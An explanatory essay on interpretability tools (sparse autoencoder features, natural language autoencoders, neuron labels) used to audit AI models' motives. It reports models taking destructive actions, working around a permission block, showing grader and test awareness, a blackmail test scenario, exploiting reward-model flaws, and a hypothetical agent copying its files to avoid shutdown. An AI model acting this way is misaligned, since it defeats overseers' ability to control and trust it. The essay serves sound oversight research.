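Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, again draws a conclusion about awareness. It reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that the company's interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

Besides awareness of wrongdoing, Anthropic monitored the model for unexpressed negative reactions and internal motivations to stop tasks early.

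The clearest change concerns grader awareness, which is the model's representation that something will score its work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two training episodes in which the model seemed to reason about a grader without writing this down, but said it hadn't tested whether this affected the output. For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured how common grader awareness was in different coding tasks and found that it rose during training. It also steered the model against grader awareness, which changed how the model communicated in those tasks. This provided causal evidence about a representation of being graded, but not about an intention to deceive.

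## Checking a label against other readings of the same activations

Suppose an agent copies its files to another server and F fires. An activation verbalizer, given the same activation vector, writes a paragraph about an AI that fears being replaced. The paragraph agrees with F's label, but how strongly this supports the label depends on how often the two methods are wrong about the same transcripts.

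### When agreement counts

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts, an agent copies its files to avoid shutdown in 100 and for some other reason in 900. Two methods each flag 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Either method alone flags 80 real cases and 180 false ones, so 31% of its flags are correct. If the methods err independently, both flag 64 real cases and 36 false ones, so 64% of the double flags are correct. If they always flag the same transcripts, only 31% of the double flags are correct, because the second method adds no information.

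Methods for reading activations share several sources of error, including the corpus and the explainer. If two labels both come from passages in a collection full of science fiction, both may describe pleading robots. If separate copies of Claude label the features, write the verbalizer's training examples, and grade the results, a habit of reading motives into machines could affect all three steps.

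The influence of the visible text is harder to rule out. An activation vector carries information about the words that came before it, so if an agent has just read that its replacement starts on Friday, almost any method of interpreting its activations will find something about replacement. A useful baseline is to give a language model only the transcript and ask what the agent was thinking. If its answer matches the verbalizer's paragraph, the activations may have contributed nothing to that paragraph.

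An auditor can also feed the verbalizer an activation from an unrelated transcript, much as a shuffled label tests a scorer. If fear of replacement still appears in the output, the verbalizer tends to produce that description regardless of its input. The best way to measure the two methods' independence would be to count how often both are wrong at once on cases with known answers, but such cases are scarce for motives.

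### How a natural language autoencoder works

The verbalizer that Anthropic uses is half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. An SAE squeezes an activation vector through a few active features. An NLA squeezes it through a piece of text:

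1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers take its activation vector h at one token, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives h in place of a token in a fixed prompt. It writes an explanation, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small error.

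The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8, so their text did not account for 20% to 40% of the variance.

This objective does not require z to be true, or even readable. Without a warm start, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation vector in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which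 training on reconstruction then raised. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helps keep the text readable.

The two models could still have developed a private code. To check, the researchers shuffled the points in the explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

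### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

NLA explanations contain many false statements. An explanation for a couplet about a hungry rabbit referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the claims that the Opus 4.6 verbalizer made about its input. It judged about 64% of the claims about the general theme plausible, compared with 28% of those naming a person, place or work and 24% of those giving a specific detail.

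A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. All of these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. "The model wants to avoid being replaced" is a claim about the model's own state, and nobody knows how often such claims are right.

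The researchers also compared NLA explanations with the SAE features active on the same tokens and found strong agreement, even though many of the explanations' specific claims were false. The two agreed because features tend to capture broad concepts and the explanations usually get the broad theme right. So if F and a verbalizer both point to shutdown, that is reasonable support for shutdown as the theme but much weaker support for the wish.

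In a later robustness study, researchers changed the descriptions Claude wrote for the warm start and retrained the system on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. They first gave every description an extra sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reconstruction training, presumably because it took up space without carrying any information about the activation.

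An NLA whose warm start used descriptions that Claude had been asked to make related to the text but false reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even with the normal warm start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as training improved the reconstruction. Much of the reconstruction seems to depend on the last part of each explanation, which usually quotes the final token. An NLA whose warm start contained only that part reached an FVE of 0.67.

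The study used a small model and little training data, and its best NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, so applying the 7.6% to Claude would be a mistake. But the result for false descriptions shows that a high FVE is not evidence that the sentences are true.

Suppose Claude had described every file transfer as an attempt to survive. Unlike the sentence about Carthage, this mistake about motives would vary with the text, so the reconstructor could learn to treat "attempt to survive" as a code for file transfers. Training on reconstruction would then do little to remove the mistake.

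A verbalizer may also infer more than the vector contains, because it is a full language model trained on many stories about AI. Given a vector that represents "server", "copy" and "Friday", it might infer a secret plan. An SAE feature is less prone to this error because it comes from a simple calculation.

### Beliefs about being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer can detect evaluation awareness, which is a model's belief that it is being tested. They couldn't observe what Claude believed, so they changed the evidence they gave it.

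One test checks whether Claude will resort to blackmail after it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude declined to blackmail him and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of the scenario, but the verbalizer's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

For a broader measure of evaluation awareness, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted a transcript as positive if a grader found awareness in any of them. The rates were 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% on ordinary conversations that users had opted in for training. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and steering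 away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

This is fairly good evidence that the measure changes with Claude's belief that it is being tested. But 26% isn't an estimate of how often Claude held that belief, because the rate depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. On the blackmail test, the verbalizer found test awareness less often than Claude expressed it in writing.

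The measure falsely flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The verbalizer had described a topic and the grader mistook it for a belief, as people also do with feature labels.

In another case, timing helped to distinguish a plan from a reaction. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a sum came to 491, but a rigged tool returned 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. They then traced which SAE features had contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, had contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92. This corroborates the explanation better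 than a second description would, because it tests part of the explanation, that the model relied on an answer it already had.

### An audit with a known motive

The researchers tested the NLA on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, for which the correct answer was known. An auditor had to find the common cause of the model's 47 trained habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. This time the auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text.

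According to Anthropic, the agent found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the NLA but no access to the model's training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented flaws in reward models.

Earlier audits with SAEs went better when the SAE's training data included the documents that taught the model about those flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that such an SAE may work partly as a search engine for incriminating documents. An auditor who finds a feature that way and then confirms it by reading the documents uses the same evidence twice.

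The NLA only partly avoided that problem. Its training text didn't include the documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had the knowledge in its weights. The same would be true in a real audit, and it helps with finding hidden knowledge, but it makes it harder to tell whether the verbalizer got the motive from a particular activation or from its own weights once the recipe came up.

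The choice of layer mattered for both methods. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the reward-model motive, while one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the motive that united them. SAE features for the motive had also been missing from later layers. If an auditor reads only a late layer, both methods can miss the motive, so agreement between them does not show that it is absent.

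A success rate of 12% to 15% is a large improvement, though most runs still fail. At 13%, ten independent runs would have about a 75% chance of producing the right answer at least once, but in a real audit nobody could tell which report was right. The NLA is therefore most useful for suggesting explanations that another method can test.

### The blocked permission

In one episode from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, SAE features and a verbalizer gave different readings of the model's activations. The model had run into a permission block and found a way around it. SAE features for secrecy and policy violation fired, but according to the verbalizer's text, the model regarded its workaround as legitimate.

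Neither label specifies the model's attitude, although read alone they suggest that the model knew the rule, broke it and meant to hide this. A model that concludes "this doesn't violate the policy" has to represent policy violation to reach that conclusion. A secrecy feature might likewise respond to restricted access, whether or not the model intends to conceal anything. The feature labels and the verbalizer's output could therefore both be correct, since the labels would identify the subject and the verbalizer would describe the model's view of it.

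The way people choose features to monitor makes a model look guiltier. A list built around misconduct will contain features for deception and rule-breaking. A feature for "has authorisation" or "routine workaround" could be just as active, but readers wouldn't see it unless the list included it.

The innocent reading, "regards its workaround as legitimate", also needs testing. It is a claim about the model's own state, and nobody has been able to check claims of that kind. If the model had written a justification for the workaround, the verbalizer could have drawn this reading from that text. The explanations below make different predictions.

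| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model considered the rule and judged the workaround acceptable | It stops using the workaround when the instructions clearly forbid it |
| The model knew it was breaking the rule, and the verbalizer repeated its excuse | It keeps using the workaround under clear instructions, and the language of legitimacy appears only after the excuse |
| The verbalizer invented the judgement | The claim varies between repeated explanations of the same token |

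Editing the explanation offers a causal test. In an experiment on Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a prompt that asked for an odd number while hinting that even numbers earned a reward. Claude usually gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they steered with a random direction. (The behaviour was fragile and didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.)

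Someone could do the same here by changing "legitimate" to "forbidden" and counting how often the model still works around the block. A drop would suggest that the judgement mattered, as long as the same edit had little effect on actions the model was allowed to take. Otherwise, the edit might only have made the model more cautious about everything.

Even if the innocent reading is correct, the episode is still a problem, because a model that sincerely considers permission blocks negotiable will probably work around them again. But the remedy would be clearer rules about what a block means rather than training against deception, since the model wasn't deceiving anyone.

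### Back to single neurons

SAE features and verbalizers both require training something on top of the model. In 2026, several groups returned to the model's own neurons, which SAEs were supposed to replace. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features did.

The idea reached a wider audience in October through Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had worked on OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons, which found few of them interpretable. He now argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. A neuron in these models can take positive or negative values, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles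 had one main function and about 7% had two related ones, though he notes that the figures depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested labels for neurons in one Qwen model. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text, and was right 95% of the time. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

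The result on the harder test is more impressive, because accuracy against random text can't distinguish a motive from its topic for either neurons or SAE features.

Reading neurons may also get harder as models grow. Tigges and colleagues found that their model could lose the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations at each step with only a 2.9% rise in its prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models needed more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number rose about twentyfold while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

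*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The neuron's automated label, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. The neuron's inputs seem unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

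In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for safety uses. They based the choice on three kinds of evidence: the passages that most activate each neuron, its automated description, and readouts from the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

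Neurons provide a partly independent check on F because they belong to the model. Training the SAE with a different seed can't make them disappear, and no SAE sparsity penalty has shaped them. If ablating a few neurons with labels about shutdown avoidance stopped an agent from copying its files, faults in the SAE couldn't explain the result. The labels are less independent, because they still come from language models reading passages that activate the neuron. Detecting harmful text is also mostly a matter of topic, so the neurons' success at that task is weak evidence that they can identify a motive.

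On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) described a related shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now puts more weight on work that could help safety within about 18 months. That includes monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The shift is a decision about priorities, not a finding that SAE labels are wrong. If anything, it increases the demand for what such labels seem to offer, since Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

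Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes nothing about its motive, agreement between a feature's label and a verbalizer's output is stronger evidence, because it is less likely to come from both repeating the model's words. But the auditor also has less text to check them against if both are wrong in the same way.
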